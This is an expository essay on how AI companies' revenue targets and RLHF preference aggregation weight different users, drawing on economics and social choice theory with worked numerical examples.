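Suppose an AI assistant has 20 subscribers, ten who value it at $35 a month and ten who value it at $20. The company charges $20 and earns $400 a month. At $35 it would lose half of its subscribers and earn only $350. It can make one of two improvements. Faster answers would be worth an extra $3 a month to each subscriber in the first group and nothing to the second. A simpler menu would be worth an extra $1 a month to each subscriber in the second group and nothing to the first.

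Faster answers are worth $30 in total, but they don't raise revenue, because the company still can't charge more than $20 without losing the reluctant subscribers. (Charging only the keen ones $38 would bring in $380, less than the current $400.) The simpler menu is worth only $10, but it lets the company charge all 20 people $21 and earn another $20. The extra $1 buys the reluctant subscribers something worth $1 to them and buys the keen ones nothing. Spence traced the problem to a lack of information, since prices don't reveal how much quality matters to people who would have bought anyway. To correct the company's choice, a regulator has to find out the average value of quality over all buyers, which is also hard.

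A company can get round the single price by selling several plans, as most AI companies do. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single AI company whose customers place a value θ, between 0 and 1, on each unit of quality. The company doesn't know any individual's θ. If it improves a cheap plan, some buyers of the expensive plan will be tempted to switch down, and it has to cut the expensive plan's price to keep them. After allowing for this, the company values a unit of quality for a person of type θ at

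*v*(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ)) / *f*(θ),

where *F*(θ) is the share of people with a lower value and *f*(θ) is how densely people cluster around θ. If people's values range evenly from 0 to 1, this simplifies to 2θ − 1. A unit of quality worth 0.9 to one user is worth 0.8 to the company, but a unit worth 0.6 to another is worth only 0.2. For a user at 0.4 the figure is −0.2, so a company that sells only subscriptions would give that person no useful service even though they would pay something for it.

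Selling several plans thus gives the people who would pay most even more weight than their willingness to pay alone would give them. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* works out the best policy for a regulator that puts more weight on consumers with a low willingness to pay. That policy combines two common kinds of regulation. One requires the firm to offer a basic version below cost but lets it price premium versions freely, and the other requires it to sell every version at cost plus a fixed fee.

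### Users who cost more than they pay

A profit target also subtracts the cost of serving each person. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so under a flat subscription a heavy user costs the company more than a light one but pays the same. Suppose each hour of use costs $0.50 and a month has four weeks. Someone who uses the assistant for one hour a week costs $2 a month, and someone who uses it for 30 hours a week costs $60. If the subscription were $20 a month, the company would lose $40 a month on the heavy user and would be better off if that person cancelled. It could break even on that person by limiting use to 40 hours a month, which would affect only heavy users.

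Version A is now the worst choice. If it raises the heavy users' time by 10%, they add 120 hours a month, which costs the company $60, and they pay nothing. Those same 120 hours made A the best choice when the company was maximizing total time.

Unprofitable users can be worth keeping because they may recommend the product to people who will pay, or upgrade later. Computing also gets cheaper, and Ji and colleagues cite steep falls in the price of running models at a given level of performance. But a company that looks only at this month's profit has a reason to discourage the people who use its product most.

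### What advertisers will pay

Advertising can turn an unprofitable user into a profitable one. Ji and colleagues report that when OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT in February 2026, people on the free plan could avoid them by subscribing or by accepting fewer free messages a day. By August the company was reporting ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Suppose the company in the example shows ads to everyone who doesn't subscribe. The table shows how much shipping each version would change the company's monthly result if that version raised both hours and payments by 10% among the people it suits best.

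| Version | Revenue, no ads | Profit, no ads | Profit with ads at $1 an hour | Profit with ads at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (heavy users) | $0 | −$60 | $60 | $120 |
| B (top subscribers) | $100 | $99 | $99 | $99 |
| C (everyone else) | $40 | $23 | $49 | $62 |

The company still ships B if an hour of users' attention sells for $1, but it ships A if the price is $1.50. The last two columns differ only in that price, and the users and their welfare are the same in both.

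The price advertisers pay to reach someone depends on what that person might buy. Someone comparing mortgages is worth more to them than someone asking how to cope with a bereavement, regardless of who benefits more from the answer. The price also depends on where people live, and Meta's revenue per user varies widely between regions. The objective can also include the advertisers' own gains directly. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates ads inside chatbot answers and defines social welfare as the advertisers' value plus the user's.

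Advertising also affects people who never see an ad. In the model of Ji and colleagues, ad revenue makes it profitable to serve some people who would have got no useful service from a company that sold only subscriptions, and some of them gain. Users of the middle plans lose because the company makes those plans worse, partly because ads reduce what people will pay for quality. Premium subscribers lose because they then have a weaker alternative to switch to, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. In some versions of the model, consumers as a whole do best with a moderate cap on advertising, since a ban would remove the money that pays for the cheapest service.

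These theoretical results assume that the company has no competitors and that ads make an assistant less useful. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Ji and colleagues think ads could do harm anyway, by making people trust the answers less or share less about themselves. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

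### The case for leaving money unweighted

Many economists know that a dollar means more to a poor person but still prefer to add up willingness to pay without correcting for income. Suppose version B is worth $1,000 to the top subscribers and version C is worth $600 to everyone else. If the company ships B and the government then moves $700 from the top subscribers to everyone else, the top subscribers are $300 ahead and everyone else is $700 ahead, so both groups do better than under C. On this view, companies and regulators should make the total as large as possible, and governments should use taxes and benefits to share it out.

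A further argument is that redistributing in other ways doesn't avoid the costs of taxation. An income tax discourages people from earning more because they keep less of each extra dollar. *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel, 2024) explains that a regulation has a similar effect if its benefits shrink as people's incomes rise. People then gain a little less from earning more, so they work a little less and the government collects less tax. Economists call this kind of cost deadweight loss.

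But this happens only when earning more changes what a person gets from the rule. Hemel's example is a minimum distance between airline seats, which would mostly benefit tall people. They earn more on average, but earning more doesn't make anyone taller, so the rule wouldn't affect anyone's reason to work. Similarly, an AI company's discount for people on low incomes would slightly reduce the reward for earning more, but better answers in a language whose speakers are mostly poor would not, because earning more doesn't change a person's first language.

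The compensation argument also depends on someone transferring the $700. If nobody does, everyone outside the top group gets nothing from version B. This is a serious problem for a product with users worldwide, because no government can tax the winners in every country and pay the losers in the others. Lang cites the corresponding result for climate policy, that a uniform global carbon price is best only if one ignores distribution or if countries can make unlimited transfers to each other.

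Other critics deny that unweighted analysis is neutral. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, calls the failure to account for the declining value of extra income a "clear empirical flaw". Government agencies in the United States already depart from individual willingness to pay by putting the same value on reducing anyone's risk of death, although richer people would pay more to reduce theirs.

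Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, gives an example of what unweighted analysis can leave out. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which it expected to raise over $100 billion in ten years. When the next administration proposed to reverse one of the measures, its cost-benefit analysis found only one material effect, a saving of $163 million in paperwork. The analysis left out any lost tax revenue because a tax payment is a transfer, in which one side's loss equals the other's gain. Leiserson would exempt tax and benefit rules from formal cost-benefit analysis rather than weight the two sides differently.

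Even if the efficiency argument is right, it supports maximizing total willingness to pay rather than a company's revenue. Subscribers valued the faster answers three times as much as the simpler menu, but the company still earned more from the menu. The heavy users might be willing to pay a great deal for version A, but the company earns nothing from them while they use it for free. Competition could narrow the gap between willingness to pay and revenue, since a rival might offer the faster answers, but anyone defending a revenue target on efficiency grounds has to show that competition does this.

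### Distributional weights in government

Governments have tried correcting for income directly. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, gives this formula:

weight of a group = (median income of the population / median income of the group)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust the incomes for household size, since a family of four needs more than a single person to live equally well. The exponent, 1.3, is an estimate of η from a review of international evidence. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5 and one with twice the median about 0.4, so £1,000 for the first group counts roughly six times as much as £1,000 for the second. Weighting is optional, but analysts who use it must show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones, so a minister can see how much of a project's value comes from the weights.

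The United States adopted a similar formula and later dropped it. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, published a new version of its main guidance, Circular A-4, with an exponent of 1.4. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final text kept the draft's recommendations for distributional weights. The economist Donald Kenkel objected that the revision no longer described standard, efficiency-based analysis. Hemel left open whether agencies should use weights, but argued that if they counted the benefits of redistribution, they also had to subtract its deadweight loss, which the circular never mentioned.

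In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the office to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version. In April the office also revoked the 2023 edition of Circular A-94, which had used the same weights for federal programmes, and reinstated the 1992 edition in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). But the administration has also told agencies to repeal or cut back rules that no statute requires, whatever their costs and benefits, according to Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, so this wasn't a full return to unweighted analysis.

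An AI company could apply the British formula to its own revenue. In the 100-user example, the top subscribers supply 2.5 times as much money as the ordinary ones, so version C would beat B if each dollar from an ordinary subscriber counted more than 2.5 times as much as a dollar from a top subscriber. With an exponent of 1.3, that happens once the top subscribers' incomes are a little over twice the ordinary subscribers'. The company would need to know its subscribers' incomes, and few subscribers would want to disclose them. The 75 people who pay nothing would still count for nothing, because any weight multiplied by a payment of zero is zero. To include them, the company would have to estimate what the assistant is worth to them.

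## What happens when raters' comparisons are pooled

A company can find out what its non-paying users want by asking them to compare two answers, which they can do as well as someone who pays $200 a month. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers combine the raters' picks into a single score for each answer. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula for fitting these scores is in effect a voting rule, and that engineers often adopt the formula without examining it as one.

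### From comparisons to one reward model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*):

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked by a rater. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance. Engineers choose the scores that make the raters' actual picks most likely. When they train the assistant on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

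This works well for one rater. If Ann prefers one answer to another 73% of the time, the two scores differ by 1. With many raters, the standard procedure discards the record of who made each pick. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the resulting scores fit an average rater who may not resemble any real one. For example, if half the raters always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one, both answers get the same score, as if everyone were indifferent.

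Some engineers use direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this method has the same problem because it uses the same formula, with scores derived from the assistant's own probabilities.

### Three sources of weight

A rater's influence on the scores depends partly on who else the company recruits. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most of the feedback favours leaving the information out, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves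 the majority a little reading but deprives low-income students of information they need to work out how to afford college.

Raters who make more comparisons also have more influence. The fit is a pooled average, so someone who judges 1,000 pairs counts ten times as much as someone who judges 100. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, for a model in which everyone's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They show what happens if users later face the same mix of choices as the raters did, and the assistant chooses between answers with the probabilities that the fit predicts. Everyone then does as well, on average, as if the company settled each question by picking a rater at random and following that person's choice, with each rater's chance of being picked equal to their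 share of the comparisons.

A company could remove this advantage by averaging each rater's answers first and then averaging across raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares this average with the pooled one in its analysis of raters' answers. The two differ by less than one point in each category, so unequal workloads don't always make much difference.

Raters' consistency is a third source of influence. The standard fit has no separate number for how closely each rater's choices follow the scores, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that include one. Suppose three raters each compare the same two answers 100 times. A rater who picks at random gives each answer about 50 wins and so favours neither. One who picks the first answer 60% of the time gives it a lead of 20 wins, and one who picks it 99% of the time gives it a lead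 of 98.

### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. Their proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can assign any score to any answer.

Let *p*(*a*, *c*) be the share of comparisons in which raters preferred *a* to *c*, and let *d* be the difference between the two scores. The logarithm of the likelihood for this pair is

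*p* log σ(*d*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(*d*)).

Its slope is *p* − σ(*d*), the gap between the actual win rate and the predicted one. Raising *r*(*a*) changes *d* in every pair that includes *a*, so at the best fit all of *a*'s gaps must add up to zero:

Σ σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)) = Σ *p*(*a*, *c*), summed over every other answer *c*.

The left side is *a*'s predicted total of wins, and the right side is its actual total. If *a* has a higher score than *b*, it has a higher predicted win rate against any third answer, and it is predicted to beat *b* more often than *b* beats it. Its predicted total is therefore higher than *b*'s, and so is its actual total. Ranking answers by score thus gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. This still holds if engineers add the common penalty on large scores.

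The totals match, but the predictions for individual pairs can be badly wrong. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five raters. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The last column of the table comes from solving the equation above for this example.

| Pair | Votes | Prediction of the fitted model |
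|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 to 0 | 82% choose red |
| Red against blue | 2 to 3 | 58% choose red |
| Blue against green | 3 to 2 | 78% choose blue |

Red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red scores highest even though three of the five raters put blue first. So pooling doesn't always favour the majority. If the raters had compared only red and blue, blue would have won by 3 votes to 2. The pooled result breaks Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

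Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this outcome as a failure, but there is a case for red. Nobody ranks it last, while two raters rank blue last. If those two strongly dislike blue, red might have the higher average utility. In a Borda count, the number of options a person ranks between two others serves as rough evidence of how strongly that person prefers one to the other.

That evidence depends on which options the engineers include. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking can change with how engineers sample the answers, even with unlimited data. If the engineers draw the two colours in each pair independently and green makes up less than a fifth of the draws, blue wins. Engineers can thus change whose favourite the assistant learns to produce just by deciding which alternatives to show.

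Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the three who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would still have 6 wins, but green would have 5 and red 4.

The fit can even rank one option above another that most raters prefer and that has a higher average utility. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, restated here for 100 raters, 60 raters value option *a* at 10 and the other 40 value it at 0. Ninety value option *b* at 3, and the other ten, all among the 40, value it at 1. Everybody values option *c* at 2. Option *a* has an average utility of 6, against 2.8 for *b* and 2 for *c*, and it beats each of them by 60 votes to 40. But *b* beats *c* by 90 votes to 10, so *b* has 130 wins in total to *a*'s 120, and the fit ranks *b* first.

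### How strong preferences lose weight

So far, each rater in these examples has always chosen the option they prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study raters who sometimes choose the other one, and do so less often when their preference is strong. Suppose an assistant could give a new answer instead of its usual one. For 70% of people the new answer is better by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30% it is worse by 5 units. The average change is

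0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8,

so people are worse off on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, supporters choose the new answer 73.1% of the time and opponents choose it 0.7% of the time. The pooled rate is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.51.

This is above half, so the new answer gets the higher score. If the opponents lost 50 units instead of 5, the average change would be −14.3, but the pooled rate would still be about 51%.

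The majority doesn't always win here either. If only 60% of people preferred the new answer, it would lose with a pooled rate of 44%, because its supporters prefer it only mildly and often choose the usual answer. Each opponent moves the pooled rate about twice as far from 50% as each supporter does, although the opponents in this example have five times as much at stake. Consistent raters therefore have more influence than inconsistent ones, but less than they would if influence were proportional to strength of preference.

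Aouad and colleagues derive a general formula for these weights. They describe an answer by a list of features, such as its length and its number of jokes. Each rater has a list β of how much they like each feature, and their utility is the sum of every feature times its number in β. If *X* is the difference in features between two answers, then *X*·β is the difference in utility. At the best fit, the fitted list β̂ satisfies

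E[σ(*X*·β̂)*X*] = E[σ(*X*·β)*X*],

where E means an average over pairs of answers and, on the right, over raters too. Now suppose *X* is Gaussian, meaning that the differences follow a bell curve, and is centred on zero. For such data, a result called Stein's lemma gives

E[σ(*X*·β)*X*] = *C* E[σ′(*X*·β)β],

where *C* describes how much the features vary and σ′ is the slope of σ. Applying this to both sides and cancelling *C* leaves

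β̂ ∝ E[*w*(β)β], with *w*(β) = the average of σ′(*X*·β) over pairs of answers.

The fitted preferences are thus a weighted average of the raters' preferences. The slope σ′ equals *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the rater's choice, where *p* is the chance that the rater picks the first answer. The slope is largest at *p* = 1/2, so raters who are torn between two answers get the most weight, just as marginal users do in a count of daily active users.

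The table applies the formula to raters who care about a single feature, scaled so that *X* has a standard deviation of 1.

| Strength of preference | Weight | Strength × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.40 |

People who care most strongly still influence the fit in the limit, contrary to what Aouad and colleagues conclude. The weight on their preference falls towards zero, but the preference grows just as fast, so the product of the two levels off at about 0.40. A person who cares 20 times as much as someone else has about twice as much influence on the result.

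The weighting can also change which features the assistant learns to produce. In an example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, half the raters value detail at 2 and jokes at −1, and the other half value detail at 0 and jokes at 1. On average, the raters like detail and are neutral about jokes. But the raters who dislike jokes have stronger preferences overall, so they choose more consistently and get less weight (0.14, compared with 0.21 for the other half). The fitted model therefore rewards jokes, a little under a quarter as much as it rewards detail.

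Discounting strong preferences isn't always a mistake. In the Pell Grant example, it hurts students who badly need the information, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to a small group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Choice noise as a unit of utility

The unit in the opponents' loss of "5 units" in the 70/30 example comes from the randomness in people's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to raters who judge each answer's utility with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The formula gives everyone's errors the same spread, and that spread sets the unit. Someone with a preference five times as strong and errors five times as large would make exactly the same choices, so this is the same problem as doubling Ann's utility numbers.

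A "strong" preference in these results therefore means a consistent one. A rater may be consistent because they have a lot at stake, because they read carefully, or because the difference between the answers is easy to see. Suppose the 30% who oppose the new answer would lose only 1 unit each, but seem to lose 5 because they make errors one-fifth as large as everyone else's. Their comparisons would look the same as if they lost 5 units and made errors as large as everyone else's. But the average change would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so choosing the new answer, as the pooled fit does, would be correct.

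In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar unit: the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, treated as equal for everyone. If a difference between two answers counts as just noticeable when a rater picks the better one 75% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry formula that difference is ln 3, or about 1.1 units, for every rater. Adding up people's utilities in these units therefore amounts to counting just-noticeable differences.

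Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that such differences make it possible to compare people using only data on their choices. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), they show that a weak condition on society's preferences leads to a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is one divided by their just-noticeable difference. If the smallest change Ann notices on some scale is 1 point and the smallest Ben notices is 4 points, a point for Ann counts four times as much as a point for Ben.

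This gives more weight to people who discriminate finely, who may not be the people with the most to gain. A trained taster can tell apart two wines that a novice can't, but the novice may enjoy them just as much. Edgeworth didn't think people must count equally. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) recounts that he thought maximizing utility led to equal treatment only under certain conditions. The paper links his views to an evolutionary ideology that made social inequality seem natural. One can use his unit without accepting that ideology, but one still needs a separate argument that a noticeable difference is worth the same to everyone.

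Asking raters for numerical scores instead of picks still doesn't reliably show how much each rater cares. *PEBS* reports that some raters use only a narrow part of a 0–100 scale while others spread their scores across it. It estimates each rater's scoring habits separately, using data from the other raters to make the estimates more stable. This can correct for differences in how people use the scale, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether someone who gives extreme scores is exaggerating or really cares more.

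### How much average utility pooling can lose

Even if everyone accepts choice noise as the common unit, raters' comparisons may not be enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility an alignment method could lose. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the best achievable average.

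In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers *a* to *b* with probability σ(*k*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))). The number *k* says how closely choices follow utilities. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D*(*k*) = (*k*/2) × (1 + e^(−*k*)) / (1 − e^(−*k*))

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part.

The proof relies on a case like this one, with *k* set to 5. A fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining four-fifths value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Average utility is therefore 0.20 for the special answer and 0.08 for each of the others. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins about half of the comparisons. The other answers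 also split evenly among themselves. A company that sees only one comparison per person therefore cannot identify the special answer, and will probably choose one of the others, whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

The problem arises because σ flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference produces nearly the same choice probability as a fairly strong one. If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, the pooled win rates would reveal average utilities. The next table shows that more precise choices make the problem worse. Its last column gives an upper bound on the distortion of RLHF when there is no limit on how far training can move the assistant from its starting point.

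| *k* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large *k*, the distortion of RLHF is at least about *k*, which is twice the best possible guarantee. These figures assume unlimited comparisons and describe the worst case, so they don't measure how much utility a typical company loses. The figures also apply to public leaderboards that rank AI models with a Bradley–Terry fit.

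The results for RLHF get worse when the assistant has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Suppose most people love answer *c*, like answer *a* a little and get nothing from answer *b*, which only a tiny minority wants. If raters almost always see *a* and *b* next to *c*, their scores depend on how often each beats *c*, and the minority's votes can put *b* slightly ahead of *a*. If the starting model almost never produces *c*, training mainly shifts probability from *a* to *b*. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *k*. If engineers don't choose the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion may have no limit.

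### How Nash learning works

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, uses a game between two players instead of giving each answer a score. Each player chooses an answer, and their payoff is the margin by which raters prefer it to the other player's. Engineers train the assistant towards a strategy that does at least as well as any opponent on average, which may mean choosing at random among several answers.

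In the three-colour example, this strategy is always to choose blue, because blue beats both red and green. Adding or removing green makes no difference. If majorities instead prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, the strategy is to choose each colour a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries. They cite a proof that maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions when the result can be a lottery.

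Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly *D*(*k*), the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This holds even when the assistant has to stay close to its starting point. The strategy that Nash learning chooses must win at least half the time against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. The proof then uses straight lines above and below the curve σ to convert win rates into limits on average utility, so no permitted alternative can have more than *D*(*k*) times the average utility of the chosen strategy.

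This guarantee still allows the outcome in the 70/30 example. With *k* = 5 and utilities scaled from 0 to 1, supporters could value the new answer at 0.2 and the usual one at 0, while opponents value the new answer at 0 and the usual one at 1. The new answer then has an average utility of 0.14 and the usual one 0.30, but Nash learning picks the new answer because it wins 51% of comparisons. People get less than half the average utility they could have had, but the ratio between the two averages, 2.1, is within the limit of 2.5.

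### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a smaller change to the standard procedure. Their sign estimator fits scores to put as many pairs as possible in the order most raters preferred, rather than to match the exact win rates. A 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split both favour one order, but reversing the second carries a larger penalty.

The method recovers the ranking by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that for every group above the average there is an equally large group the same distance below it. Let *t* be the average difference in utility between two answers, and let ε be one person's departure from that average. The share of people who choose the first answer is

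*g*(*t*) = E[σ(*t* + ε)].

When *t* is 0, the departures cancel by symmetry, so *g*(0) = ½. Since *g* rises with *t*, more than half of people choose the first answer exactly when its average utility is higher.

The joke example satisfies this assumption, because the two groups are equally large and differ from the average by opposite amounts. With enough data, the sign estimator would correctly learn that people are neutral about jokes on average. The 70/30 example doesn't satisfy it, since supporters are 1.8 above the average and opponents are 4.2 below it. The sign estimator, like RLHF and Nash learning, would choose the new answer.

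Symmetry is plausible for some disagreements, and it holds in a standard economic model where tastes follow a bell curve. It is less plausible when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else, as in the Pell Grant example. The method did better than the standard fit in simulations where symmetry didn't hold exactly. Its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data. The exact calculation is very hard in general, so engineers have to replace the sharp step between right and wrong with a smooth curve, which they make steeper during training.

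### What data about each person would add

A company can learn more by asking each person for two comparisons. In the example where every pair looked like a coin flip, suppose each person compares the special answer with two others. If the choices were all coin flips, 25% of people would pick the special answer both times. Instead, about 31% would, because the minority almost always picks it. But RLHF and Nash learning ignore which comparisons came from the same person, so Gölz and colleagues' lower bound applies to them no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

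Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same rater to estimate how much tastes differ, and then make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers aren't enough to identify the full mix of preferences in a population, and that raters must rank three or more.

Data on raters' groups would also help. If the college chatbot's company knew which raters had low incomes, it could fit a separate model to each income group and weight the models by each group's share of all students, not its share of customers. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct training can learn the best overall policy if every type of user judges every pair. But the training can use only the pairs on which all types agree, and the researchers also prove that no direct method can make consistent use of the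 rest. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which requires more training and storage.

Someone still has to decide how to combine the separate models. Comparisons determine each person's utility only up to an added constant, so they can't show who is worse off overall. Shirali and colleagues prove that a weighted sum is the only rule that combines people's utilities one answer at a time and gives the same ranking whatever those constants are. They recommend weighting all users equally.

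Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a designer could openly choose other weights or limit how much anyone loses, for example by requiring that nobody does worse than if the assistant chose between answers at random. The best policy under such a limit still maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the limit. But they estimate each person's utility by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's choices, so utility is still measured relative to the noise in those choices. A rater who hurried through the comparisons would look like someone with little at stake, and the designer would underestimate how much that person could lose.

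## Experiments and simulations that change the weighting

The proofs about pooled comparisons show that a company can change which answer wins by changing how it combines raters' picks, but not how much this matters outside worked examples. Several research groups have tested this by counting the same people, real or simulated, in different ways.

### The sign estimator on simulated people

To test their method, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose true average utility they knew, which no survey of real raters provides. They used 200 "digital twins", each a summary of one real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave each summary to the language model GPT-4o-mini and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities they worked out each twin's list of preferences, and they treated the average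 of the 200 lists as the population's true average utility.

They then simulated picks by the twins and fitted them with both the standard Bradley–Terry model and the sign estimator. With 200,000 picks, the standard fit was 63° away from the true average preferences and the sign estimator was 41° away (0° is a perfect match and 90° is no relation). On a more practical measure, the standard fit ranked the answer with the lower average utility higher in 11.6% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so in 8.2%, a reduction of 29%. If answers varied equally in every direction, an error of 63° would reverse 35% of pairs, so much of the error must concern features on which real answers rarely differ.

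The sign estimator did better even though its proof requires symmetric tastes, which nobody had imposed on the twins. Its advantage grew when the twins disagreed more. After the researchers increased the variance of the twins' tastes twelvefold, the standard fit got 18.2% of pairs wrong and the sign estimator 11.2%. Sorting the twins into two segments and fitting a separate model to each improved on the standard fit, but three or five segments did worse than two, perhaps because each model had less data. The sign estimator beat all of these segmented fits without using any record of who made each pick.

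The twins are probably more alike than real people. For a random pair of answers, two twins' chances of choosing the first differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Earlier research found that language models given such summaries could predict people's answers to other survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but predicting which chatbot answer someone would like is a different task. The averages also don't show which twins gained, since a fit can move closer to the average person's tastes but further from some individuals' tastes.

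### Keeping or discarding disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The raters judged toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on five-point scales, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of this data and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

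The first comparison varied which group supplied the ratings and kept the number of ratings from each group equal. Men had rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings.

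How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5. A majority vote gives 1, ignoring the third person's objection. An average gives 2 after rounding, and requiring full agreement drops the answer from the data. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
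|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. Coarser rating scales also shrank the change in toxicity, to −0.225 with three points instead of five and to −0.198 with a simple yes or no.

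Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting discards. Part of the effect may be due to the amount of data, though. If raters disagreed about 85% of answers, the unanimous data set would contain only about 260 of the original 1,761. The amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did so much better than using the first rating, since both leave one number per answer. But an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, even if everyone has the same underlying opinion. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of including minority views from the benefit of measuring more accurately.

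It also doesn't show who gained. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. To find out whether the models trained on women's ratings served women better, the researchers would have had to ask women to rate those models' answers. People who found the original answers acceptable might have preferred the less heavily changed versions.

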